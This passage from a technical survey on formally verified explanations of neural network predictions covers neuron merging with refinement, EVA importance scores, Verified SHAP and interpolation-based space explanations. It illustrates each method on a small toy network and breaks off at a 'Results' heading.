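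Ladner and Althoff measured the trade-off on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units, at a radius of 0.005. A tolerance of 0.1 left 24 per cent of the units, but the verifier then succeeded on only 69 per cent of the images it could verify with the full network. A tolerance of 0.005 left 42 per cent of the units, and the verifier succeeded on all of those images.

On the toy network with features 2 and 3 free, h1 is ReLU(x2) and h2 is ReLU(−x2), so both lie in [0, 1]. Each has a weight of 1 in B's score, so merging them gives one unit with a weight of 2, known only to lie in [0, 1]. B's score could then be as high as 3, with 2 from the merged unit and 1 from h3, which is above 2.6. Like plain intervals, the merge loses the fact that h1 and h2 cannot both be positive, and every bound on B equals the one in the interval column of the first section's table.

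Counting one shared interval twice works here because both weights are positive. Bassan and colleagues use this shortcut in their worked example but warn that it isn't sound in general. If h2 had a weight of −1, the two weights would add to 0 and the merged unit would seem to have no effect, although h1 − h2 can be anything from −1 to 1. The real rule keeps the intervals separate and gives [−1, 1].

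An older method, from *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019), merges ReLU units so that the small network's output is at least as high as the original's for every input, not just those in a particular region. It first splits each unit into up to four copies, so that raising a copy's value either always raises the output or always lowers it. It can then merge copies of the same type, which leaves at most four units per hidden layer if it merges as many as possible. According to *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), a merged unit takes the minimum or maximum of the incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones.

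Ladner and Althoff use intervals computed for a particular region, which lets them handle other activation functions, such as sigmoid, but makes the small network valid only for that region and its subsets. The network stays valid during branch and bound, which splits a region into smaller ones, but the deletion algorithm enlarges the region each time it frees a feature. Bassan and colleagues therefore build a new small network for each query, which takes little time because the merging needs only interval bounds.

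### What carries over to the original

For any input in the region, each merged unit's true output lies in its interval, so its contribution to the next layer lies within the interval that replaced it. The true values in the next layer therefore lie in the sets that the small network computes. The same argument applies at each later layer, so the original logits lie in the small network's output set. If the predicted class has the highest logit everywhere in that set, for every input in the region, it also has the highest logit in the original network, and the features held fixed are sufficient for both networks.

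A failed proof on the small network doesn't carry over to the original, because another class may score highest somewhere in the output set without ever doing so in the original network. On the toy network, {1, 3} is minimal for the merged version, as it was with intervals, but not for the original. However, a set that is minimal for the original and sufficient for the small network is also minimal for the small network, because the original could do without any feature that the small network could do without.

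### The refinement loop

To find smaller explanations, Bassan and colleagues undo some of the merges whenever the small network is too imprecise. Their algorithm goes through the features in a fixed order, starting with those to which the output is least sensitive. For each feature it does the following:

1. Build a small network for the region in which this feature and all those already freed can vary.
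2. If the verifier proves the prediction on the small network, free the feature.
3. If not, take a counterexample for the small network and run the original network on it. If the original also changes its prediction, fix the feature for good.
4. If the original keeps its prediction, the counterexample is spurious and exists only because of the merging. Split some of the merged units and test the feature again.

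The small network starts with 10 per cent of the original units and gains another 10 percentage points at each refinement. At 100 per cent it is the original network. The check of each feature starts at the network size that the previous feature needed, because queries usually get harder as more features become free.

On the toy network, suppose the loop tries to free the features in the order 2, 3, 1. With feature 2 free, the merged network bounds B by 2, so the loop frees the feature and {1, 3} remains. With feature 3 also free, the bound rises to 3, and the verifier could return x2 = x3 = 1 as a counterexample. B scores only 2 there in the original network, so the counterexample is spurious and the loop splits the merged unit. Separate linear bounds on h1 and h2 lower the bound to 2, and the explanation shrinks to {1}. Freeing feature 1 then produces the real counterexample x1 = x3 = 1,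 so the loop keeps feature 1 and stops with {1}.

Each explanation is a subset of the last because the loop never puts a feature back. It doesn't need to, since every proof on a smaller network also holds for the original. If refinement only splits units that were merged before, the refined network's output sets lie inside the coarser network's, so anything provable on the coarser network remains provable. Merging from scratch at the new level could group different units and break this nesting. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) imposes the same condition in ordinary verification and restricts the order in which merges can be undone.

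Searching each network separately does not always give nested results. On the toy network, {1, 2} is minimal for the merged version and {3} is minimal for the original, and neither set contains the other.

Bassan and colleagues prove that their loop ends with the same minimal explanation as the deletion algorithm on the original network. The proof assumes that the verifier can decide every query once all the units are restored, but zonotope bounds can leave a query undecided even then. The result also depends on deciding each feature before moving to the next. But elsewhere they write that the search moves to a finer network when it can free no more features with the current one. Under that procedure, a feature that failed on a coarse network would be retested only after later features had been freed, which could lead to a different explanation.

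### Measured speed and size

The main experiments use three image classifiers. The MNIST digit network is fully connected, with 200 sigmoid units per layer. The CIFAR-10 network has two convolutional layers followed by layers of 128 and 64 units, all with ReLU. The GTSRB traffic sign network has two convolutional layers and one layer of 128 units, all with sigmoid. The radius is 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB but 0.001 for CIFAR-10, because the CIFAR-10 network is not very robust.

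The baseline runs the deletion algorithm on the full network. The table gives average times for complete runs, and average explanation sizes when both methods are stopped at a time limit.

| Data | Full run, original network | Full run, with merging | Time limit | Features at limit, original network | Features at limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
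| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Merging cuts the running time by between 36 and 56 per cent. The difference in size looks more impressive, but it only shows how far each method had got when time ran out. Given enough time, both should reach the same explanation. The limits are also favourable to merging, since they fall just below its average running time and at about half the baseline's. (An appendix table gives 101.7 features for GTSRB with merging. That is probably a copying error, because it equals the standard deviation of the baseline's result.)

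Queries run much faster on smaller networks. On GTSRB, an average query takes 1.9 seconds with 10 per cent of the units and 15.7 seconds with 90 per cent. But if the network is too coarse, the search soon stops freeing features. On MNIST, keeping the network at 10 per cent throughout left 507 features fixed after 100 seconds. Keeping it at 50 per cent left 286 fixed, and keeping it at 90 per cent left 373 because the queries took longer. Changing the level during the search left 204, fewer than any fixed level did.

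On CIFAR-10 this flexibility hardly mattered. A fixed level of 90 per cent left 311 features, almost the same as the 308 with refinement and far fewer than the 449 with the full network. Removing only a tenth of the units helped a surprising amount, probably because many ReLU units are zero throughout the region, so merging removes them at any tolerance. Ladner and Althoff found that only about 55 per cent of the units remained in one ReLU network, almost regardless of the tolerance. The CIFAR-10 query times also fit this explanation, since they barely change between 50 and 90 per cent. Much of the gain may then come from deleting these inactive units, which requires no approximation.

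Bassan and colleagues say that the benefits are greater for larger models with more nonlinear units. Their evidence is mixed. On three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, merging saved 29, 25 and 29 per cent of the time. On a small text classifier with few nonlinear units, it saved only 0.05 seconds out of 0.71.

The largest reported difference in running time is for a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Merging took 36 seconds per explanation, while Wu and colleagues reported 8,815 seconds for VeriX. Most of this difference probably comes from the use of different verifiers, because merging at best roughly halved the time in the direct comparisons.

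### Stopping early

Stopping the loop early gives a larger explanation that still carries the full guarantee, which is useful when a complete run takes hours, as it does for traffic signs. However, a pixel may be in an unfinished explanation because a counterexample showed it was needed, because the small network was too coarse to free it, or because the loop hadn't reached it. It would help to mark these cases differently, as De Palma and colleagues do when they separate "counterfactuals" from "unknowns".

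Bassan and colleagues also suggest that the intermediate explanations give users a more detailed view of the prediction. They colour each pixel by the size of the network needed to free it. In one traffic-sign image, the coarsest network was enough to free the red ring around the sign, which they take to indicate that the ring isn't very important.

The toy network gives a reason to doubt this reading. If the loop tests the features in the order 2, 3, 1, it can free feature 2 on the merged network but needs the split to free feature 3. If it tests feature 3 first, it can free feature 3 on the merged network but needs the split to free feature 2. Feature 2 is irrelevant in both cases, since it belongs to no minimal explanation at radius 1. The colours therefore partly show the order in which the loop tested the features, which came from a sensitivity ranking. The merged units also have no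 meaning of their own, because the rule groups units by their range in one region and regroups them for each query.

Bassan and colleagues show example images but don't test whether seeing several levels of explanation helps people understand a prediction better. Without such a test, the intermediate explanations are best treated as steps in a computation that a user can safely interrupt.

### Surrogate models

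Surrogate models, which are much more common in explainable AI, are also simpler stand-ins for a complicated model. LIME, for example, samples inputs near the one being explained, records the original model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The explanation then describes the fitted model and is not guaranteed to hold for the original.

A linear surrogate for the toy network shows what can go wrong. The least-squares fit to B's score, over points spread evenly across the region of radius 1, is

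B ≈ x1 + x3/2 + 0.92.

This never exceeds 2.42, so the surrogate predicts A everywhere and its minimal explanation is the empty set. The surrogate matches the network's class on about 99 per cent of the region, but the network predicts B when x1 = x3 = 1, so the empty set is not a sufficient explanation for the network. FAME's linear bound over the same region, B ≤ x1 + x3/2 + 2.5, has the same slopes as the fitted line. Some of the network's scores lie above the fitted line but none exceed the bound, so only the bound can rule out a counterexample.

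Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the original's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes comparing the outputs either overall or near the input being explained. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures fidelity near the input by computing the root-mean-square error over 50,000 synthetic points around it. For the toy surrogate, this error is about 0.28, which doesn't reveal the missing counterexample. More samples would measure the average error more precisely but still wouldn't bound the worst-case error.

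The errors can be frequent on real data. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) uses explanations of positive decisions as rules and checks them against the true model on test data. LIME's rules had false positive rates of 19.78 and 15.71 per cent on two credit datasets and 3.33 per cent on a loan dataset. Explanations taken directly from the true model's rules had no false positives.

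A high-fidelity surrogate may still leave out what makes the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real data worse than linear models trained directly on that data.

Surrogates remain popular partly because they need only a model's outputs, while neuron merging requires all of the model's weights and a verifier that can handle the reduced network.

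## Importance scores computed from guaranteed bounds

The methods so far all return an unranked set of features, but the same bounds can also give each feature an importance score. An analysis first bounds how far a rival class can get ahead of the predicted class when every feature varies. It then fixes one feature at its original value and computes the bound again. The feature's score is the drop from the first bound to the second, so a high score means that fixing the feature greatly improves the worst case over the region.

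On the toy network at radius 1, the highest scores of B and the resulting feature scores are:

| Method | All free | Feature 1 fixed | Feature 2 fixed | Feature 3 fixed | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Linear bounds | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Intervals | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2, 2, 1 |

With exact values, feature 2 scores 0, which is consistent with its absence from every minimal explanation at this radius. With linear bounds, it scores 1, the same as feature 3. With intervals, it scores the same as feature 1 and higher than feature 3.

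Feature 2's linear score comes entirely from loose bounds. The chords overestimate B's maximum by 1 when features 1 and 2 both vary, but they give the exact maximum once feature 2 is fixed. The bound therefore falls from 4 to 3 while the true maximum stays at 3. Half of feature 1's score also comes from loose bounds.

### How EVA computes its scores

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, introduced scores of this kind for image classifiers with a method called EVA. They start from a quantity called the adversarial overlap. For a predicted class c and a region R, it is

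AO(R) = the maximum of f_c′(x′) − f_c(x′), over all inputs x′ in R and all classes c′ other than c.

This is the smallest margin in the region with its sign reversed, so a positive overlap means that some input changes class. EVA replaces the overlap with an upper bound U(R), which is the highest upper bound on any rival's logit minus the lower bound on the predicted class's logit. The score of a group of features u is

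EVA(u) = U(R) − U(R_u),

where R_u is the part of R in which the features in u keep their original values.

The first term is the same for every group, so scoring n groups takes n + 1 analyses, most of which can run in parallel. Any method that bounds the logits works, including intervals and CROWN. On realistic networks, though, bounding the two logits separately gives a looser U than bounding their difference directly.

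The second term, U(R_u), can be more useful than the score, because u is a sufficient explanation if U(R_u) is negative. With linear bounds on the toy network, U(R_u) is −0.6 when feature 1 is fixed, but a reader can't tell from the score of 2 alone that it is negative. A tool could easily report both numbers.

EVA can also explain a class that the network didn't predict, such as why an image of a 4 is not a 9. It then computes the overlap for that class alone. To find the direction of the change, Fel and colleagues run the analysis once with changes that only raise pixel values and once with changes that only lower them, then subtract the second score from the first. The sign of the result indicates whether to add or remove part of the stroke.

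These directions can mislead even when the bounds are exact. On the toy network with B as the target, the signed scores of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −1 and 1, which suggests lowering feature 2. But B's score doesn't change when x2 changes sign, so neither direction can matter more. Feature 2 gets a negative sign because the upward region also lets x1 rise, and once x1 is at 1, changing x2 adds nothing. In the downward region x1 can't rise, so changing x2 has its full effect.

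### Scaling to large vision models

Fel and colleagues found that most bounding methods don't scale easily to networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For these they use a hybrid method:

1. Draw random images from the region and run the first part of the network on each.
2. Record the smallest and largest value of every unit at a chosen layer.
3. Treat these ranges as a new region, and compute sound bounds for the rest of the network over it.

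The guarantee still holds only for step 3, where the bounds on the logits cover every combination of unit values inside the recorded ranges. Those ranges may not contain every value that images in the original region can produce, so the method proves nothing about changes to the image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid "sacrifices theoretical guarantees".

In the ImageNet test, the chosen layer was the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units. Only one weighted sum per class comes after it, so the proof covers the last of the 16 layers and sampling covers the other 15.

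The hybrid's bounds can be too tight or too loose. Suppose it splits the toy network after the hidden units and draws only the inputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.4, −0.4, 0.2). The highest recorded values of h1, h2 and h3 are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, so B's bound is 2.5. Because that is below 2.6, the hybrid would appear to prove A, although B can reach 3. With many more samples the bound would approach 5, because the recorded ranges don't capture the link between h1 and h2. On a photograph the samples are likely to miss the extremes by a wide margin, since thousands of independent random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum.

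Fel and colleagues expected verifiers to improve enough for the original EVA to run on deeper networks. Verifiers have since improved, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that they can now routinely certify moderately large convolutional and residual networks, though transformers remain difficult. EVA is still harder than routine certification because it requires a tight bound, not just one with the right sign, and its published experiments used very large regions.

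### Results on image benchmarks

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They scored the cells of a 12-by-12 grid rather than single pixels. The radius was 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. In VeriX, Wu and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 for MNIST, a tenth as large.

The evaluation used four measures of explanation quality. Deletion replaces pixels with random values, highest importance scores first, and tracks the class probability. The probability should fall quickly, so a lower Deletion score is better. Insertion starts from random values and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. μFidelity takes random groups containing a fifth of the features and correlates each group's total importance score with the fall in probability when its features are replaced. Robustness-Sr measures the smallest change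 to the top-ranked features that flips the class, and lower is better.

The MNIST results include several versions of EVA and one that estimates the overlap by random sampling, without bounds. Greedy-AS, the main competing method on robustness, uses adversarial attacks to build its ranking.

| Method on MNIST | Average U(R) | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-Sr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
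| EVA, combined bounds | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |
| EVA, backward bounds (CROWN) | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| EVA, forward linear bounds | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| EVA, intervals | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| Sampling only | – | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 0.067 |
| Gradient saliency | – | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 |
| Greedy-AS | – | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 0.061 |

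EVA leads on three of the four measures when it uses its best bounds. It took 1.29 seconds to produce a batch of explanations that took Greedy-AS 335 seconds. Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds give better explanations. This is broadly right, although forward bounds do slightly worse than interval bounds on every measure despite being much tighter.

The sampling version casts doubt on whether the guarantee produces the good results. Sampling beats three of the four verified versions on all four measures. On CIFAR-10 it also beats the verified version on μFidelity, 0.397 to 0.352, and slightly on robustness, but does worse on deletion and insertion. It takes more than ten times as long as EVA on both datasets. Fel and colleagues prefer the verified version mainly because sampling has no guarantee, a judgement that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats.

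EVA ranked first on deletion and μFidelity and second on insertion and robustness against the ten outside methods on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are weaker. The hybrid had the best insertion score, 0.289, but Grad-CAM++, a gradient-based method, reached 0.285 and took 0.19 seconds to produce a hundred explanations, compared with 6,454 seconds for the hybrid. The hybrid ranks second on μFidelity according to the paper's text, but third in its table.

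### Scores for support vector machines

EVA needs a new analysis for each group of features, while Pal, Ranzato and colleagues (2024) compute all the scores from a single analysis in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine uses a similarity function, called a kernel, to compare an input with selected training examples, called support vectors. It then adds up the weighted similarities, and the sign of the total determines the class.

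Their abstract domain is a restricted zonotope. It represents the classifier's output as

a₀ + a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ + aᵣeᵣ,

where each symbol ranges from −1 to 1. The symbol eᵢ stands for feature i, and the single symbol eᵣ collects every error from nonlinear operations. The importance of feature i is the absolute value of aᵢ, and the error term plays no part. If the analysis starts from the whole input space, the scores describe the classifier in general. If it starts from a small region around one input, they describe that prediction.

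For a linear kernel, the scores are exact. If a classifier computes 0.5·x1 − x2 with both features in [−1, 1], x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 1, the absolute values of their weights.

With other kernels, the error term can be spurious or hide a real effect. In one example from Pal and colleagues, which uses a quadratic kernel, the analysis returns e₁ − 2e₂ + eᵣ. The squares in this classifier cancel and leave exactly x1 − 2·x2, so the scores are right and the error term is spurious. In another of their examples, the classifier computes 2·x1² + 6.83·x2 + 1, with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between about −0.29 and 0. Each feature can change the output by 2, but x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.5. This is because x1² has no overall slope between −1 and 1, so the analysis puts all of x1's influence into the error term.

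Pal and colleagues also add a domain for unordered categories, which avoids the impossible combinations that intervals allow. It stores two values for each category, one for when the category is active and one for when it isn't, and combines them only in ways that leave exactly one category active. This helps a lot with radial basis function kernels, which measure similarity by distance. For such a classifier on the Adult income dataset, the share of people whose prediction provably doesn't change with their recorded gender rose from 42.4 to 97.9 per cent.

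The main comparison is with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures the loss of accuracy. As a reference, Pal and colleagues sampled thousands of points and counted how often a limited change to one feature flipped the class. They converted all the scores to grades and measured each method's distance from the reference. On the German credit dataset, with changes of up to 0.4 and 10,000 points, the distances were:

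| Kernel | Bound-based score | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Radial basis function | 1.73 | 4.24 |
| Polynomial | 4.47 | 5.74 |

Across nine classifiers and ten versions of the reference, the new score was closer to it in 65 of 90 comparisons, tied in 14 and further away in 11. Ten of those 11 comparisons involved one polynomial classifier trained on Compas, a dataset about reoffending. Pal and colleagues attribute this to imprecise bounds for polynomial kernels.

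The reference measures sensitivity to changes, which favours the new scores, whereas permutation importance measures a feature's contribution to accuracy. A feature can matter for one and not the other. The difference in speed is harder to dispute. On Adult, the new scores took under half a second, while permutation importance took about 10,000 to 25,000 seconds.

### Reading coefficients from a neural network

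The same procedure works on a neural network, since zonotopes already keep one symbol per feature. With every feature of the toy network free, the analysis gives

B = x1 + 0·x2 + 0.5·x3 + 1.25, plus or minus an error of up to 1.25.

The scores are therefore 1, 0 and 0.5, the same as the costs that FAME computed for these features over the same region. These values can be used in a proof only if the approximation error is kept, as FAME does in its constant term.

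Feature 2's score is correct here, but partly by coincidence. Its coefficient is 0 because h1 rises with x2 at the same rate as h2 falls. Fixing features 1 and 3 leaves the coefficient at 0, even though B then equals the absolute value of x2 and ranges from 0 to 1. Feature 3 scores half as much as feature 1, even though fixing either one lowers B's true maximum by 1.

The method is exact for linear kernels but not for networks with unstable units. Each unstable unit adds an error, and in the toy network the total error of 1.25 is larger than any of the scores. A deep network has many more unstable units, and collecting their errors in a single symbol would prevent later layers from cancelling them. The results on linear classifiers are therefore weak evidence about deep networks, which Pal and colleagues didn't test.

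### The objection to differences of bounds

A sound upper bound can be too high but never too low. Subtracting one upper bound from another loses this property. If E(R) is the amount by which U(R) exceeds the true overlap, then

EVA(u) = true score of u + E(R) − E(R_u).

The computed score therefore mixes a feature's effect on the network with its effect on the precision of the analysis. The extra terms only raise scores on the toy network, but they can lower them on others. Suppose a rival's score is 2 − ReLU(2 − h1 − h2), which is h1 + h2 capped at 2. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 both when features 1 and 2 are free and when feature 1 is fixed. Feature 1 therefore gets an importance score of 0, even though fixing it lowers the true maximum from 2 to 1. Whether an importance score is zero or positive doesn't prove whether the feature matters.

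Fel and colleagues prove a theorem about EVA's ranking for the case where the radius equals the distance to the closest counterexample and there is only one such counterexample. The features it changes then have positive scores and the rest score 0, so the ranking is the best possible for Robustness-Sr once all the changed features have appeared in it. But the proof uses the true overlap, which EVA doesn't compute. The theorem is also of little use for the distance used in the experiments, which is the largest change to any single feature. Once one feature has changed, changing the others by the same amount doesn't increase that distance. The closest counterexample will therefore usually change nearly every feature, so the theorem will usually apply only near the end of the ranking.

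Even exact importance scores can be 0 for two features that together decide the class. This happens when a rival class's score is the larger of the two features, because fixing either one leaves the other free to reach the same maximum. Scoring the features as a group would reveal their importance, but someone has to think of testing that group.

EVA's scores are quick to compute and do well on the usual benchmarks, and a rough ranking is enough for some purposes, such as choosing a traversal order for the deletion algorithm. These are good reasons to use EVA as a heuristic, but they don't show that the guarantee makes the scores trustworthy, especially since sampling often does about as well.

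Another kind of guarantee limits how much the scores can change. Fel and colleagues bound the change in EVA's scores when the input moves slightly, for networks whose outputs can't change too fast. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives similar limits for scores computed by removing features, when the input or the model changes. These limits ensure that scores are stable, but not that they are correct.

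### Bounding the score itself

Bounding both terms from above and below resolves the objection. If the true overlap lies in [L, U] with all features free and in [L_u, U_u] with u fixed, then the true score lies in [L − U_u, U − L_u]. Any concrete input gives a lower bound on the overlap. On the toy network, with unlisted features at 0, B scores 3 at x1 = x3 = 1, 2 at x1 = 1, and 2 at x2 = x3 = 1. Together with the linear upper bounds, these inputs place the scores of features 1, 2 and 3 in [1, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 2], so only feature 1 provably matters. Branch and bound could then narrow the intervals to the exact scores of 1, 0 and 1.

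Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, do this for Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all possible sets of the other features. These scores measure average effects, where EVA's measure the worst case. The algorithm starts with all the sets in one group and uses bound propagation to find a lower and an upper limit on the feature's contribution within the group. It then splits the group according to whether a set includes some other feature, and repeats. If s features have been decided in this way and r of them are included, the group's weight in the average is

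1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r)),

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features from s. Adding up the weighted limits gives guaranteed bounds on the score. Groups whose two limits meet need no more splitting, so the algorithm can finish without visiting every set.

On tabular data, the usual exact method ran out of memory beyond about a million sets. Verified SHAP found exact values with up to 2²⁵ sets, about 34 million, in a median of 316 seconds. On a sonar dataset with 2⁶⁰ sets, it bounded every score to within 10 per cent of the network's output in 13 seconds, but couldn't reach 1 per cent within ten minutes. It also explained an MNIST image, divided into an 8-by-8 grid, exactly in 34 seconds, partly because the output was constant across many of the sets.

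Whether the method can obtain tight bounds depends on the network and data as well as the number of features. Boetius and colleagues couldn't obtain tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. The user can at least see this from the wide interval, whereas EVA would return a single number that doesn't show how loose the underlying bounds were.

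## Explanations as ranges and regions of inputs

A sufficient explanation fixes features at exact values, so its guarantee doesn't cover inputs where those values differ even slightly. On the toy network, the explanation {1} guarantees class A when x1 is exactly 0, but not when x1 is 0.01. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* that a rule about patients exactly 1.825 metres tall gives less insight than one about patients from 1.75 to 1.84 metres tall.

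### Ranges

Izza and colleagues start from a minimal sufficient explanation X and replace each fixed value with a set of values Eᵢ that includes the original one. The result is an inflated explanation if

for every input x′ with x′ᵢ in Eᵢ for all i in X, the class of x′ is the class of x,

and if no Eᵢ could be any larger without breaking this guarantee. For a number, Eᵢ is usually a range. For a category such as the colour of a car, it is a list. Features outside X can still take any value in their domain, which is [−1, 1] for the toy network here.

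To widen the explanation {1}, let x1 vary from −1 up to a limit t while x2 and x3 stay free. B's highest score is then t + 2, at x1 = t, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1. This is below 2.6 for every t below 0.6, so "x1 = 0" becomes the rule "x1 is below 0.6". The new rule is just as easy to read and covers 80 per cent of the inputs in the region.

An abstract domain can prove only part of this range. With linear bounds, the limit on B's score is

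2(t + 1)(t + 2)/(t + 3) + 1,

which stays below 2.6 only up to about t = 0.168. With intervals the limit is 2t + 3, which is already too high at t = 0. Splitting the range helps. If one pass of linear bounds covers x1 from −1 to 0 and a second covers x1 from 0 to t, the provable limit rises to about 0.38. With thin enough slices it approaches 0.6, because the chords give B's exact maximum when x1 has a single value.

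Izza and colleagues find the ends of each range by moving them outwards in small steps and checking the guarantee after every step. One of their examples is a rule that grades students on either a weighted average of quiz, exam and homework marks or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher. A student with 5 in the quiz and 8 for the project gets a B, and those two marks are a sufficient explanation. Widening them in steps of 0.2 shows that any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 combined with any project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantees a B. The true upper limits are slightly higher, about 6.67 and just under 9, but the next step would have overshot them.

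The experiments used random forests, not neural networks. A forest compares each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so the method has only finitely many ranges to try. It could widen explanations on 35 of 38 datasets, in about seven seconds on average.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) extended the idea to small ReLU networks and removed the steps. Its method, Onestep, uses an optimiser to find the nearest value of a feature at which the prediction can change, then ends the range just before it. The optimiser encodes each ReLU exactly, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the unit is active.

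Widening one feature's range can leave little room to widen another's. At radius 1.5, {1, 3} is a minimal explanation of the toy network's prediction. If Onestep widens feature 1 first, x1 can rise to just below 1.1, but x3 can then barely rise above 0. A second method, Twostep, first widens each feature by only part of its available range, then widens them all again. When the first step uses half of each available range, the upper limits are about 0.83 for x1 and 0.28 for x3. The resulting box covers 46 per cent of the region, compared with 43 per cent for Onestep.

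Rocha Filho and colleagues also counted how many inputs in each dataset fall inside an average explanation. The networks had one hidden layer with as many units as features. The table shows some of the results, with the best of three settings for Twostep.

| Dataset | Features | Inputs in dataset | Covered by Onestep | Covered by Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 748 | 149.55 | 162.46 |
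| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.15 | 33.85 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 7.42 | 8.90 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.06 | 1.07 |

The paper's abstract reports an increase in coverage of up to 72.6 per cent. This figure comes from the glass dataset, where the average number of inputs covered by an explanation rose from 1.46 to 2.52. On all five datasets with 13 or more features, an explanation covered almost nothing except the input it was computed for. A box's share of the input space shrinks quickly as features are added. For example, a box that spans 80 per cent of the range of each of 30 features contains about 0.1 per cent of the space.

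### Regions that relate several features

A box limits each feature separately, so it can't express that a high x1 is safe when x3 is low. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) allow an explanation to be any logical formula over the features, as long as every input that satisfies it gets the class being explained. Fixed values and ranges are special cases of these space explanations. In practice, the formulas mostly consist of linear inequalities.

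Three inequalities describe exactly where the toy network predicts A within radius 1:

- 2·x1 + x3 < 2.6
- x1 + x2 + x3 < 2.6
- x1 − x2 + x3 < 2.6

Together they cover about 99 per cent of the region. The largest box containing only class A inputs, with x1 and x3 both below 0.8, covers 81 per cent.

### How interpolation turns a proof into a region

To find such inequalities, Labbaf and colleagues use Craig interpolation, which comes from a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1957. It starts from two statements that can't both be true. For the toy network they are:

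1. The input is the original one, so x1 = x2 = x3 = 0.
2. The features lie in [−1, 1], the hidden units and scores follow from them as the network prescribes, and B scores at least 2.6.

An interpolant is a third statement that follows from statement 1, contradicts statement 2, and uses only variables that appear in both. The hidden units appear only in statement 2, so the interpolant can contain only the input features. No input that satisfies the interpolant can belong to class B, because the interpolant contradicts statement 2, and the original input satisfies it because it follows from statement 1. Any interpolant is therefore a space explanation that includes the original input.

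The solver gets the interpolant from its proof that the two statements conflict. Once the solver assumes a sign for each unit's incoming sum, all the conditions are linear. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, adding up suitable multiples of them gives an obvious contradiction.

When all three sums are positive, statement 2 requires 2·x1 + x3 ≥ 2.6. Statement 1 implies x1 ≤ 0 and x3 ≤ 0, and adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 2·x1 + x3 ≤ 0, which contradicts that requirement. The inequality 2·x1 + x3 ≤ 0, which follows from statement 1, is therefore an interpolant for this case.

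Negating the part that came from statement 2 instead gives 2·x1 + x3 < 2.6, a much larger region. Any value between the two limits, such as 1.3, also works.

Two more cases need a constraint, the ones where x3 and exactly one of the first two sums are positive. They give the same limits on x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 − x2 + x3. In the remaining cases B can't reach 2.6 anywhere in the region, so they need no constraint. With all three limits at 0, the constraints cover 28 per cent of the region. At 1.3 they cover 77 per cent, and at 2.6 they cover the whole of class A. The toy network is an easy case because its class A region is convex. In general, the result depends on which proof the solver finds.

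The solver reasons about every ReLU exactly rather than using abstract interpretation. This exactness lets the region reach the decision boundary, but it also makes large networks a problem. A linear-bound analysis can produce a region too, with much less computation. FAME's bound on B's lead over the full region, x1 + x3/2 − 0.1, proves class A wherever x1 + x3/2 is below 0.1. This single inequality comes from one pass and covers 55 per cent of the region.

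### The options in SpEXplAIn

Labbaf and colleagues implemented interpolation in a tool called SpEXplAIn, which uses the logical solver OpenSMT2. It has three main operations:

- **Generalize** computes an interpolant from any starting explanation, such as the original input or a set of ranges. The user chooses among five algorithms, named from "stronger" to "weaker". Weaker formulas exclude fewer inputs and so cover more.
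- **Reduce** removes inequalities that the proof doesn't need. A thorough version continues until none can go.
- **Capture** widens only a few chosen features and holds the rest at their original values, which shows how those few interact.

Reduce shortens a formula and enlarges its region. On the toy network with the limits at 0, the inequality 2·x1 + x3 ≤ 0 alone guarantees A, so dropping the other two inequalities raises the coverage from 28 to 50 per cent. With the limits at 2.6, the region is larger, but all three inequalities are necessary.

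### Results

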